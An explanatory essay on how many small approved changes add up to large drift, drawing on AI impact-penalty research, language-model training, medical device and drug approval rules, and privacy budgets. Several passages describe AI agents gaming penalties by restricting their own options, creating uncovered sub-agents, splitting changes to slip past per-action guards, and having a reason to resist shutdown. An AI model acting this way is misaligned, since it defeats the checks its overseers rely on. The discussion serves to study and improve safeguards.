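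| Charge for a step of size s | One step of 10 | Ten steps of 1 | A hundred steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s² | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| s | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Square root of s | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 per step, whatever its size | 1 | 10 | 100 |

If the charge for a step of size s is sᵖ and the sponsor divides a total change D into n equal steps, the total charge is n(D/n)ᵖ, or Dᵖ · n¹⁻ᵖ. When p is greater than 1, the total falls as n rises. When p equals 1, splitting makes no difference, and when p is less than 1, splitting raises the total.

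A squared penalty is sensible for the risk of a single large step, because the error in forecasting a step also grows roughly with the square of its size. But a sponsor who divides the change into a hundred equal slices reduces the total penalty by 99 percent. An adoption margin works more like the last row, because each proposal must clear it separately.

Charging for the total distance from a fixed baseline gives a very different result. Suppose each unit of movement gains the sponsor one point. If each step of size s is charged 0.05s², any step smaller than 20 units gains more than it is charged. This holds for every step, so the policy can drift without limit. If the total charge is instead 0.05x², where x is the distance from the start, each further unit adds about 0.1x to the charge. That exceeds the gain of one point once x passes 10, so the sponsor stops there, although the formula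 and the weight are unchanged.

Designers can make a penalty depend only on the end result. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a penalty by Griffin and colleagues (2022) that adds any increase in the distance from a baseline and subtracts any decrease. Ignoring their discount for later steps, suppose the measure is squared distance and a policy moves from a baseline of 0 to 1, then to 2, then to 3. The penalties are 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 9, the same as for a single jump to 3. Splitting a change into steps doesn't lower the total, whichever function of distance the penalty uses.

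Such refunds also make the penalty depend on net displacement instead of path length. Without refunds, at one point for each cent of movement, the parking charge's steady climb from 100 to 130 cents and its back-and-forth that ended at 110 both incur 30 points. With refunds, the steady climb still incurs 30 points, but the back-and-forth incurs only 10. That is fairer to a council that tried a change and withdrew it, but refunds for moving back also create an incentive to offset.

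With its inaction baseline, the vase gridworld penalised the agent for the whole deviation at every step for as long as it lasted, rather than penalising it once or giving points back. This kind of penalty slightly favours slow change, because the distance from the baseline is smaller in the early periods. At one point per unit per period, a policy that moves 10 units at once incurs 200 penalty points over 20 periods, while one that moves one unit in each of the first ten periods incurs 155.

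### When an agent should undo its own work

The agent should close the door it opened but shouldn't put the vase it rescued back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues explain the difference by the purpose of each action. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should undo its effects when they are no longer needed. Keeping the vase intact was the reason for the task, so the agent should leave that result in place.

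In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues came to prefer the inaction baseline to the stepwise one because it gives the agent a reason to close the door. To protect the vase, they proposed changing the task reward so that the agent earns one point for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it. The agent then loses future points if it puts the vase back. This requires the designer to know what the task is for, which is reasonable to expect even of a designer who cannot list everything the agent should avoid.

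Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore harm after the task is complete. Many tasks have no clear end point and give rewards gradually. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

The last objection has a close counterpart in government. An agency that receives a budget every year that a problem stays solved is less likely to abandon the solution than one that receives a single bonus, but it is also less likely to agree that it should close.

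Another option is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, the comparison would begin from a world with the vase off the belt, so the agent would have nothing to offset. The agent with the door earns nothing until it reaches the shop, so it would still have a reason to close the door on its way out. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements.

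An institution can restart the comparison by re-baselining, which means replacing the old baseline with a newer one so that past drift no longer counts. This may be reasonable after a legislature has openly debated and endorsed the current retention period. But a ministry that can decide for itself when a reform is complete can also reset its measured drift to zero whenever it likes.

Naiff and Goel note that reversing an old change can do serious harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. They suggest that a limited incentive to offset a change within a short period might be acceptable. Closing a new road after a month inconveniences a few drivers, but closing it after twenty years harms people who have built houses along it. An inaction baseline that goes back twenty years does not account for that harm unless the measure of deviation includes it.

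Lindner and colleagues regard offsetting as an unsolved problem and call for a new kind of baseline. They suggest drawing a causal diagram of the task. The agent would have to leave in place whatever follows from achieving the goal, but could undo its other effects. A legislature could do something similar by recording which effects a law is meant to have, but lawmakers often support the same law for different reasons.

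### Why no baseline does everything

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Closes the door | Registers slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Researchers disagree about which of these properties to give up. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing the world with one in which nobody had ever switched the agent on, a form of the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise version to remove the incentive to offset. Krakovna and colleagues also favoured the stepwise version in 2018, before they changed their minds. Naiff and Goel reject the starting-state baseline, because a world that never changes seems undesirable, and consider a compromise between the other two. None of them recommends the starting-state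 baseline for a world that other people are also changing.

Changing the starting date of the comparison cannot solve the problem. In the door and vase cases, the agent has acted and could now undo what it did. Comparing with the world before the action encourages the agent to undo it in both cases, and comparing with the world after the action encourages this in neither. To treat the cases differently, the designer has to add information about purposes to either the task reward or the penalty.

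Penalties that measure what an agent could do have another flaw, whichever baseline they use. An agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own future choices, even choices it never intended to make. Suppose the penalty depends on how quickly a delivery robot could reach a fuse box it has no reason to touch. Its ability to reach the box is 0.9 to the power of the number of moves required. On its route, the robot goes from ten moves away to three and back to ten, so its ability rises from 0.35 to 0.73 and falls again. Both changes count, for a total penalty of 0.76.

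If the robot first locks the fuse box behind a timer for 30 moves, its ability drops to about 0.04. It incurs a one-time penalty of 0.31 and can then complete its 14-move route without further penalty. Its movements are the same as before, but its total penalty is less than half as large.

A ministry could do the same with a reporting rule that measures growth in its powers. It could expand the powers it cares about and, for two years, give up one it never meant to use.

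Naiff and Goel also discuss Armstrong's argument that an agent can get round a limit on its own power by creating a second agent that the limit doesn't cover. Institutions commonly do something similar. A police force that may not keep location data for more than 30 days can buy older data from a private company, and an auditor who measures only the force's own archive would find no drift.

### Larger environments and language models

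These ideas come from gridworld experiments, and the measures are hard to apply exactly to anything much bigger. The 2020 paper's exact method ran out of memory when there were three boxes to push instead of two. The neural-network version still ran, and cut side effects from three per episode to about one. Turner and others later tried attainable utility in more complex simulations, but *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, largely because they require an agent to observe the state of its world.

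*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents. A group of weaker evaluators scores each possible action against a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The default applies afresh at each step, so this is also a stepwise comparison.

Developers also use simpler safeguards. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse, and another that gives each use of a tool only the permissions it needs. If a guard examines each action separately, an agent can still make many small, reversible edits that add up to a change nobody would have approved.

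The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline also comes up when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. They often subtract from the reward a penalty for the distance between the model's output probabilities and those of a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage of training. This copy serves as a starting-state baseline and helps keep the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Some training algorithms also restrain how far each update moves the model from the version just before it, which resembles a per-change cap.

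A fixed reference model can eventually hold back useful learning, so some developers replace it from time to time with a recent copy of the model in training. This re-baselining makes the same total movement add up to less measured divergence, because the usual measure of distance, Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows roughly with the square of the change when changes are small. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, it is exactly half the squared distance between their averages. Moving the average by 10 therefore gives a divergence of 50 from a fixed reference. If the developers replace the reference after each unit of movement, each of the ten stages gives a divergence of 0.5, for a total of 5.

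Replacing the reference may well be right if the model really is improving and the developers have other ways to check it. But each later measurement then shows only how far the model has moved from the latest copy. To know the total change, the developers have to keep the original and compare the current model with it directly.

### Where the comparison with institutions breaks down

Interference is less of a problem for written rules than for the state of the world. The sushi moves without any action by the agent, but a 30-day limit stays at 30 days until somebody changes it. If the approval process is the only way to change the limit, the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same. An auditor can then compare the current limit with the original 30 days without encouraging anyone to interfere.

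The two baselines differ again when a court or another legislature can also change the rule, or when the auditor measures effects instead of text. Privacy can decline even if the rule stays the same, for example because a phone that reports its position every minute produces far more data in 30 days than one that reported it every hour.

The inaction baseline is usually more appropriate for effects, but institutions cannot observe it. The gridworld researchers could simulate what would have happened without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues show that chance makes this baseline difficult to establish even for an agent. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on one visit in ten. The agent should not intervene when the visitor would have broken the vase anyway, and it should not break the vase on the other nine visits. To tell these visits apart, the designers would have to replay the same visit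 without the agent, which they can do only in a simulation.

Officials must instead rely on a forecast, and they may benefit from adjusting it. Naiff and Goel make the same point about an agent that measures impact with its own model of the world. If a ministry can argue that retention would have reached 70 days without any approvals, 78 days will look like a small change. An institution can limit this by publishing the forecast before the first change and recording the reasons for any revision.

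Doing nothing is also not always a safe default. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Any harm smaller than a crash then looks acceptable by comparison. Similarly, some laws lapse unless legislators renew them, and some benefits lose value every year unless someone adjusts them for inflation. In those cases, it may be better to compare a proposed change with a policy that people have agreed is acceptable than with what would happen if officials did nothing.

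The weight of the penalty is hard to choose in either setting. A designer might start with a very high β and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range of useful weights can be very narrow, and Lindner and colleagues add that lowering β in fixed steps might skip that range. The agent would then go straight from doing nothing to doing harm. An institution that relaxes its limits by trial and error runs a similar risk, and it can't start over if something goes wrong.

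An agent in a gridworld bears the penalty for all of its own actions, but the changes in an approval process may come from many unconnected sponsors. If the penalty is the squared distance from a fixed baseline, the first one-unit step adds 1 and the tenth adds 19 (10² − 9²), so the tenth sponsor is penalized nineteen times as much as the first for a change of the same size. This discourages drift, as intended, but it also gives every sponsor a reason to apply before the others do.

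## Comparing each version with the last: evidence from medical approvals

Gridworlds are far simpler than any real approval process. Medicine offers closer evidence, because regulators have for decades approved new treatments and devices by comparing each with an earlier one. Trials and patient registries also record how well the products work, so researchers can check whether quality has declined.

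### Non-inferiority trials and bio-creep

A new drug can be worth having even if it works no better than the existing one, because it may be cheaper, safer or easier to take. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the existing one. Researchers set a margin in advance, such as five percentage points, and the new treatment passes if the trial gives strong enough evidence that it is worse by less than that margin, if at all.

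Unlike an adoption margin, which requires a gain, a non-inferiority margin permits a loss, so even the quantity that the trial measures can fall step by step. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) explains that this decline, called bio-creep, happens when a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials.

Suppose a diagnostic test has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning it detects 90 of every 100 people who have the disease. With a margin of five points, its replacement may detect as few as 85, and the next replacement as few as 80. After ten approvals, sensitivity could fall to 40 percent, even though every replacement met the standard.

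That is the worst case, and under the usual standard of proof, a replacement that is truly five points worse passes only about 2.5 percent of the time. Replacements with smaller losses pass much more often. In a trial with two groups of 1,000 people with the disease, a first replacement that is truly two points worse passes about 57 percent of the time. Ten such losses would lower sensitivity to 70 percent.

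The way regulators set margins can make this worse. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, American and European guidelines ask for a margin that preserves part of the old drug's effect, typically at least half, and is no wider than the smallest difference that matters to patients. Suppose a drug helps 20 more patients in every 100 than a placebo does. A successor that preserves half of that effect helps 10 more. If researchers calculate the next margin from the successor's own effect, the third drug may help only 5 more than a placebo, and the fourth only 2.5.

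*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials. In the article's example, every later drug would then have to help at least ten more patients than a placebo, no matter how many drugs came in between.

Badly run trials also make approval easier. If a tenth of the participants switch to the other group's treatment, the groups become more alike, and the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. More generally, as *Through the looking glass* describes, a trial that cannot distinguish a good drug from a useless one will probably fail to show that a new drug is superior, but may well show that it is "not inferior". A decision market with very few informed traders poses a similar risk.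 Its prices would barely react to any proposal, so an adoption margin would block almost every proposal, while a rule that blocked only clearly harmful ones would let almost all of them through.

Another remedy is to test the whole range of options at once. When doctors want to shorten a treatment, testing each shorter course against the last one that passed invites bio-creep. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids this by comparing many durations in a single trial. A decision market could similarly price police retention periods of 30, 60, 90 and 365 days together, instead of pricing a three-day extension each quarter. Traders would then have to consider the long periods directly, although the prices would still leave out privacy if the welfare measure did.

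### A simulated test of approval rules

Bio-creep is a greater risk for software than for drugs, because companies can produce updates quickly and cheaply. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a company that proposes a new version of a diagnostic program at every time step. An automatic rule decides whether to approve each version, using patient data collected after the company proposed it.

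The program has two scores, sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people whom it correctly identifies as healthy). A new version is acceptable compared with an older one if it is no more than five points worse on either score and better on at least one. Feng and colleagues compared six rules:

- **Never update:** keep the first version.
- **Approve everything:** adopt each new version without testing it.
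- **Last version:** approve a version if a test at the 5 percent level shows that it is acceptable compared with the one now in use.
- **First version:** run the same test against the original.
- **All versions:** require a version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of mistakes.
- **All versions with rewards:** do the same, but allow more tests or weaker evidence after the company proves a clear improvement.

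In the first simulation, the company's proposals slowly deteriorate. Each is worse than the last by half the margin (2.5 points) on one score and better by a quarter of the margin (1.25 points) on the other, and the score that gets worse alternates. Each proposal looks like a fair trade, but both scores fall by 1.25 points every two steps, so after twenty steps both are 12.5 points lower.

The researchers ran this simulation 50 times, with 200 time steps in each run. They counted an approval as bad if the new version was unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. These are the averages:

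| Rule | Versions approved, including the first | Most bad approvals in any window of about 15 steps | Final sensitivity (%) | Final specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1.00 | 0 | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| Last version | 9.86 | 1.18 | 71.5 | 71.9 |
| First version | 2.22 | 0.06 | 77.9 | 77.8 |
| All versions | 1.96 | 0 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
| All versions with rewards | 1.94 | 0 | 77.7 | 78.2 |

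The last-version rule approved about nine updates, and both scores fell by about seven points. The other rules that tested proposals lost only about one point. The researchers left "approve everything" out of the comparison because it ends with a program that is no better than guessing.

Comparing with the first version looks like the obvious solution here, but it did badly in the second simulation. There, proposals improve for the first 15 steps, then alternate between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. Sensitivity and specificity were almost identical, so this table gives only sensitivity:

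| Rule | Versions approved, including the first | Most bad approvals in any window of about 15 steps | Final sensitivity (%) | Average sensitivity over the run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1.00 | 0 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Approve everything | 99.00 | 15.00 | 71.1 | 76.2 |
| Last version | 3.74 | 0.02 | 80.1 | 79.1 |
| First version | 43.36 | 6.30 | 74.9 | 76.6 |
| All versions | 2.94 | 0 | 79.9 | 78.7 |
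| All versions with rewards | 2.92 | 0 | 79.9 | 78.7 |

Among the rules that tested proposals, the first-version rule produced by far the most bad approvals and had the lowest average. Approving everything was the only policy that produced more bad approvals, and never updating was the only one with a much lower average. The first version had a sensitivity of about 70 percent. Once the program has improved to 80 percent, a proposal at 72 percent is a large step backwards, but it passes because it still beats the first version. A fixed early baseline prevents decline below the starting level but does not protect later improvements.

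The all-versions rule did well in both simulations. If its tests were perfect, no score could fall more than five points below the highest that any approved version had reached. The diagnostic test that started at 90 percent could then never fall below 85, even after a hundred approvals.

A similar rule for police data would compare each proposed retention period with the most protective one ever adopted. If legislators cut the period from 30 days to 20, later proposals would have to stay close to 20. This protects improvements, but it may also make legislators less willing to try a cut, because they could not easily undo it. Like a welfare measure, the rule does not protect qualities that nobody scores.

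Careful rules also delay good updates. In a third simulation, the company retrained its program on a growing set of data. Every rule that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity between 95 and 96 percent, but average sensitivity over the run was 92.2 percent for approving everything, 84.0 for the last-version rule and 82.5 for both all-versions rules. In a fourth, each proposal was four points better than the version in use. Average sensitivity was 79.0 percent for approving everything, 77.1 for the last-version rule, 75.3 for the all-versions rule without rewards and 75.7 for the one with rewards. These losses might be acceptable for a medical test, but patients who missed a better version would still have been worse off.

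### Why the allowance for mistakes has to be renewed

The more proposals an institution tests, the more bad ones pass by mistake. The all-versions rule therefore limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of W time steps. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 and W was 15.

Each new version uses part of this allowance, and that part becomes available again when the version's test drops out of the window. If the rule divides the allowance equally, each version gets about 0.013 and therefore needs much stronger evidence than a test at the 5 percent level requires.

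Having more earlier versions doesn't increase the risk of approving a bad proposal. The rule compares a proposal with the oldest approved version first, then with the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. A bad proposal can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should have failed.

An unlimited window would limit mistakes over the whole life of the program, but the rule would never get any of the allowance back. Suppose it uses half of what remains on each proposal. The first gets 0.1, the tenth about 0.0002 and the twentieth about 0.0000002. Soon no realistic amount of evidence would be enough to approve even an excellent update. Statisticians call this alpha-death, after the Greek letter they use for the permitted chance of error.

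With a very short window, approvals continue but mistakes accumulate over the years. Even with W = 15, the limit would permit about 2.5 bad approvals over 200 steps. Feng and colleagues conclude that their rules cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could do a full analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

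A decision market could use the same idea to set its adoption margin. With the forecast errors assumed earlier, a margin of half a point lets through about two of every 100 worthless proposals. If sponsors make 100 such proposals a year, the margin would have to rise to about 0.72 points to cut the number adopted to 0.2 a year, and higher still if sponsors made more. At that margin, the market would usually reject real improvements worth half a point.

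### When the patients change

Those results assume the patients stay broadly the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated a population in which the relative quality of two versions kept changing, so proposals that were worse on average sometimes looked better. The all-versions rule approved less than one update per run on average, yet final sensitivity was 63.3 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for the original program.

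A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), describes a rule that learns how cautious to be. The rule runs several approval strategies side by side, from rejecting every update to adopting each one immediately, and gives more weight to those that have recently performed well. It can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty, in which case a hospital could refer the patient to a specialist. This option let Feng prove that the average loss is at most the penalty plus a chosen margin, assuming the population changes by only a limited amount at each step.

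In simulations, repeated testing worked well when the population was stable and badly when it changed just after each approval. A more defensive method worked badly in the first case and well in the second. In all four settings, a version of the learning rule that chose among 12 strategies did at least as well as the best fixed strategy.

Feng then used real records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019 to predict which patients would die in hospital. For a program trained at the start and never updated, the average loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the ten years. Approving every quarterly update gave an average loss of 0.075, and the learning rule gave about 0.08. In a second test, which predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews, the original program's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Repeated testing did best, and the learning rule did nearly as well.

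Refusing all updates isn't safe either, because an unchanged program can perform worse as the world around it changes. A reviewer who compares a new version's current score with the original's old score will confuse this decline with the effect of the updates.

With software, a reviewer can make a better comparison by running both versions on today's patients, which gives something close to an inaction baseline. A town cannot apply both a 30-day and a 78-day retention rule to the same cases, but it could keep the old rule in a few districts and compare the results.

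### The ancestry of a hip implant

Real approvals can also form long chains. In the United States, many medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. That earlier device, called the predicate, may have reached the market the same way.

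*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013) traces the predicates of the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket. The ancestry spans more than five decades and 95 devices, including 52 socket components and 15 heads and sleeves for the ball side of the joint. It branches like a family tree, so these were not 95 successive approvals. The paper notes that the FDA had never assessed many 510(k) predicates for safety and effectiveness, and that some had gone out of use because of poor results.

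The ASR XL had a porous surface that bone could grow into, a metal-on-metal joint, and heads of 57 to 63 millimetres, larger than those of the total hip implants used as its predicates. No earlier device had combined these features, but the review compared selected features with those of earlier devices. Scheppele's Frankenstate has the same problem because it is a new combination of parts that each had a precedent.

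Many of the implants failed early, and DePuy recalled them in 2010. According to the article, as quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the high rate of repeat surgery was evident in the Australian joint registry after nine months. Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem before approval.

The number 95 makes this look like stronger evidence of drift than it is. The most serious mistake may have come at the last step, when reviewers treated a new combination as a series of familiar parts. If so, the problem was one large change that looked small, rather than the sum of many small changes. The implant was also chosen for study because it failed, so the case doesn't show how often long chains end badly.

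Supporters of the 510(k) process point out that most devices that go through it are not high-risk, and that requiring a full trial for every modified catheter or infusion pump would keep useful improvements from patients. In 2011 the law professor Ralph Hall reported that more than 99 percent of the submissions he studied had not led to a recall of the most serious kind. Critics point to a study from the same year by Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen, which found that 71 percent of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k). The two findings are compatible, because far more devices go through 510(k) than through full premarket approval. Even full approval doesn't always involve randomised trials, as Rita Redberg, the hip study's senior author, told UCSF, her university, in 2013.

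Also in 2011, an Institute of Medicine committee recommended replacing the process, because equivalence to an old device is not evidence of safety. The FDA kept the process but changed parts of it. In 2014 it told manufacturers they could not take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another. In 2016 it required full premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips. Since 2019, makers of some well-understood devices have been able to meet published performance criteria instead of testing directly against a predicate.

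A 2023 draft guidance also advised manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Infection Control Today reported that, at the time of the hip study, a voluntarily recalled device could still serve as a predicate unless a court had found it misbranded.

Of these reforms, the published criteria do the most to prevent drift in the qualities they cover, because a fixed standard doesn't fall when the latest device is slightly worse.

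### Plans for changing AI devices in advance

The FDA normally requires a new submission when a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For AI software that changes often, this would mean many separate reviews. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan instead. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and later changes that follow it need no new submission.

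The agency explains what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025). A plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them and what criteria they must meet, and assess their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission.

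When a manufacturer uses a program with a change plan as the predicate for a new device, the law requires it to compare the device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Suppose the FDA clears a program with a sensitivity of 87 percent, and updates under the plan lower this to 84 percent. The manufacturer must still compare the new device with the original program at 87 percent, so updates that the FDA has not reviewed separately can't lower the standard for the next device. The updated program can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission, which is a form of re-baselining that requires a new review.

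For the manufacturer's own updates, the protection depends more on the plan. StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, says the assessment of benefits and risks should compare the modified program with the original and consider the combined effect of all the planned changes, which would address cumulative drift directly. However, the manufacturer writes this assessment before making the changes, so it is partly a forecast. FDA guidance is also only a recommendation unless it cites a legal requirement.

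An auditor should therefore look at the criteria in the plan. If every update must have a sensitivity of at least 85 percent and the tests are accurate, the program's sensitivity cannot drift below that level. But if an update may be up to five points less sensitive than the version in use, bio-creep is possible even when the manufacturer follows the plan.

China's regulator uses a different threshold, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. It does not allow programs to keep learning while in use. A manufacturer that retrains a program on new data needs a new review only if performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version. The regulator therefore judges small updates by their combined effect until the next registration, which is an advantage over comparing each update with the one before it.

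The weakness of the Chinese rule is that a small test rarely finds a significant difference. With 100 patients in each of two groups, a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 85 percent would be significant only about one time in five. Otherwise, the manufacturer could treat the update as minor. A non-inferiority test with so few patients would usually fail, and the manufacturer would have to collect more data.

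## Setting a budget for total change

A fixed standard prevents drift when people can agree on one in advance, as they can for the sensitivity of a diagnostic test. When they cannot agree, they can set a cumulative budget, which limits the total change over a series of revisions, measured from a stated baseline. For example, legislators who do not know the right retention period for police location data can still decide how much it may change before they want to vote on it themselves.

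Suppose the decision markets can at most double the original 30 days that police may keep location data. Seven extensions of 10 percent bring the period to about 58 days. An eighth would bring it to 64, which is over the 60-day cap, so the markets can add only another day and a half. Anyone who wants a longer period has to ask the legislature, which must then consider whether police should keep the data for more than two months. At four extensions a year, that debate could come within two years.

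The limit should be in days. An official who adds up percentages will count seven 10 percent extensions as 70 percent and allow three more before reaching 100 percent, by which time the period is 78 days.

A designer has to choose the baseline, whether the budget ever renews, whether it counts net change or the sum of all changes regardless of direction, and who may use it. The baseline is easy to choose if the budget and the approval process start on the same day, but institutions often adopt a budget only after someone has noticed drift. If ten extensions have already brought the period from 30 days to 78, a budget that lets the period double would permit 156 days measured from 78, but only 60 measured from 30. With the 30-day baseline, the period is already 18 days over the limit when the budget takes effect. Legislators could cut the period to 60 days, or leave it at 78 and allow no more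 extensions until they have voted on that length. Leaving it at 78 disrupts fewer investigations and still puts the whole 48-day increase to a vote.

### Renewing the budget

A lifetime limit will sooner or later block a change that people want, so it is tempting to renew the budget every few years, as some rules for medical software renew their allowance for bad approvals. This table gives the longest possible retention period under four rules, all with a 10 percent cap and four changes a year:

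| Rule | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap only | 64 days | 138 days | 295 days | About 61,000 days |
| One doubling, ever | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| A doubling every two years | 60 days | 120 days | 240 days | 30,720 days |
| 30 more days every two years | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days | 330 days |

A budget that renews limits only how fast policy can change. If the budget lets the retention period double every two years, it looks strict at first, but after six years the period is only 55 days shorter than it would be under the cap alone. After twenty years, police could keep location data for 84 years. Each renewal also resets the baseline, so the next doubling starts from the length the last one reached. Allowing 30 more days at each renewal instead avoids this compounding, though the total still has no upper limit.

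The designer must also decide whether any unused allowance rolls over. If it does, it can build up during a quiet period and allow a burst of changes later. If it lapses, sponsors have a reason to use it while they can, even for extensions they don't much need.

### Adding up losses of privacy

The clearest mathematical model of a budget comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about one member. A hospital might publish the number of its patients who have a disease, after adding random noise to the count. Let M be the noisy procedure, x and x′ two databases that differ in one person's record, and S any set of possible results. The procedure has a privacy loss of at most ε (epsilon) if, for every such choice,

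Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

When ε is 0.1, including the person's record makes any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. A snoop who starts out 50 percent sure that the person is in the database can be at most 52.5 percent sure after seeing the result.

If the hospital answers a second question from the same data, the two ratios multiply, so the epsilons add. This is the basic composition theorem, which *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) traces to Dwork and colleagues. After 100 questions at 0.1 each, the total is 10, and the same snoop could be up to 99.995 percent sure, even though each answer alone revealed little.

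This sum is a worst case, and over many questions it is usually too pessimistic. The advanced composition theorem, set out in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), gives a lower figure in exchange for a small probability δ′ that the loss exceeds it. For k questions with a loss of at most ε each, the bound is

ε′ = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(exp(ε) − 1)

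With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.00001, the first term is 4.80 and the second 1.05, which add up to about 5.9.

| Questions at 0.1 each | Basic bound | Advanced bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

The basic bound is lower for fewer than 29 questions, so the hospital can use whichever bound is smaller. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath derived an even tighter bound in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013).

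The advanced formula has the same structure as the coin-toss calculation for retention periods. The first term accounts for chance and the second for a slight bias. In the hospital's case, chance errors partly cancel only because the hospital adds fresh random noise to every answer. Sponsors who keep proposing extensions add no such noise, so someone budgeting for policy changes should use the plain sum.

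Both theorems hold even if the snoop chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, which is reassuring if strategic sponsors are a concern. They also cover questions on unrelated topics, so the hospital can count everything it publishes from the data against one budget. With a lifetime budget of 1 and the basic bound, it can answer ten questions at 0.1 each and must then refuse the eleventh, even if the research would be useful.

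Policy has no equivalent of these theorems, because changes to different rules can do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. Counting days reliably limits only the number of days.

### Apple's daily allowance

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect data from its customers' devices, adding noise before the data left them. It did not publish its values of epsilon. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked them out by decompiling the software, changing its settings and watching what it sent (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

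They found that each item sent had a privacy loss of 1 or 2. The code contained a fixed maximum of 2 per item, much like a per-change cap. A daily allowance also limited the number of items of each type:

| Type of data | Loss per item | Items added to the allowance each day | Permitted loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
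| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The allowance grew every day, and any unused part rolled over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days built up an allowance of 20, which the software could use within two days if that person typed emoji in ten languages. The permitted total after t days was 16t, with no lifetime limit, so it passed 50 on the fourth day and reached 5,840 after a year. Tang and colleagues point out that a risk proportional to exp(1) is radically different from one proportional to exp(50).

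These are upper limits, and the actual losses were probably smaller. The links feature did not yet work on the Mac, which left a maximum daily loss of 6 there and 14 on the version of the iPhone software that Tang and colleagues examined. Apple also sent no user or device identifiers with the reports. That may reduce the risk considerably, but the researchers left the question to later work.

The daily allowance was also growing, and customers had no easy way to find out. Between two versions of the Mac software, the allowance for new words rose from one item a day to two. A test version of iOS 11 permitted at least 29 more units of loss a day than the earlier systems, partly because Apple had added new types of data with their own allowances.

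### Air-quality increments

The US Clean Air Act sets a non-renewing budget for added pollution in areas where the air is cleaner than national standards require. The budget is a permitted rise above a baseline, which the Environmental Protection Agency's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information* (2015) calls an increment. For the annual average of sulphur dioxide, the increment is 2 micrograms per cubic metre in Class I areas, which include large national parks, and 20 in ordinary Class II areas. It is 40 in Class III areas, a category for states that want to allow more industry.

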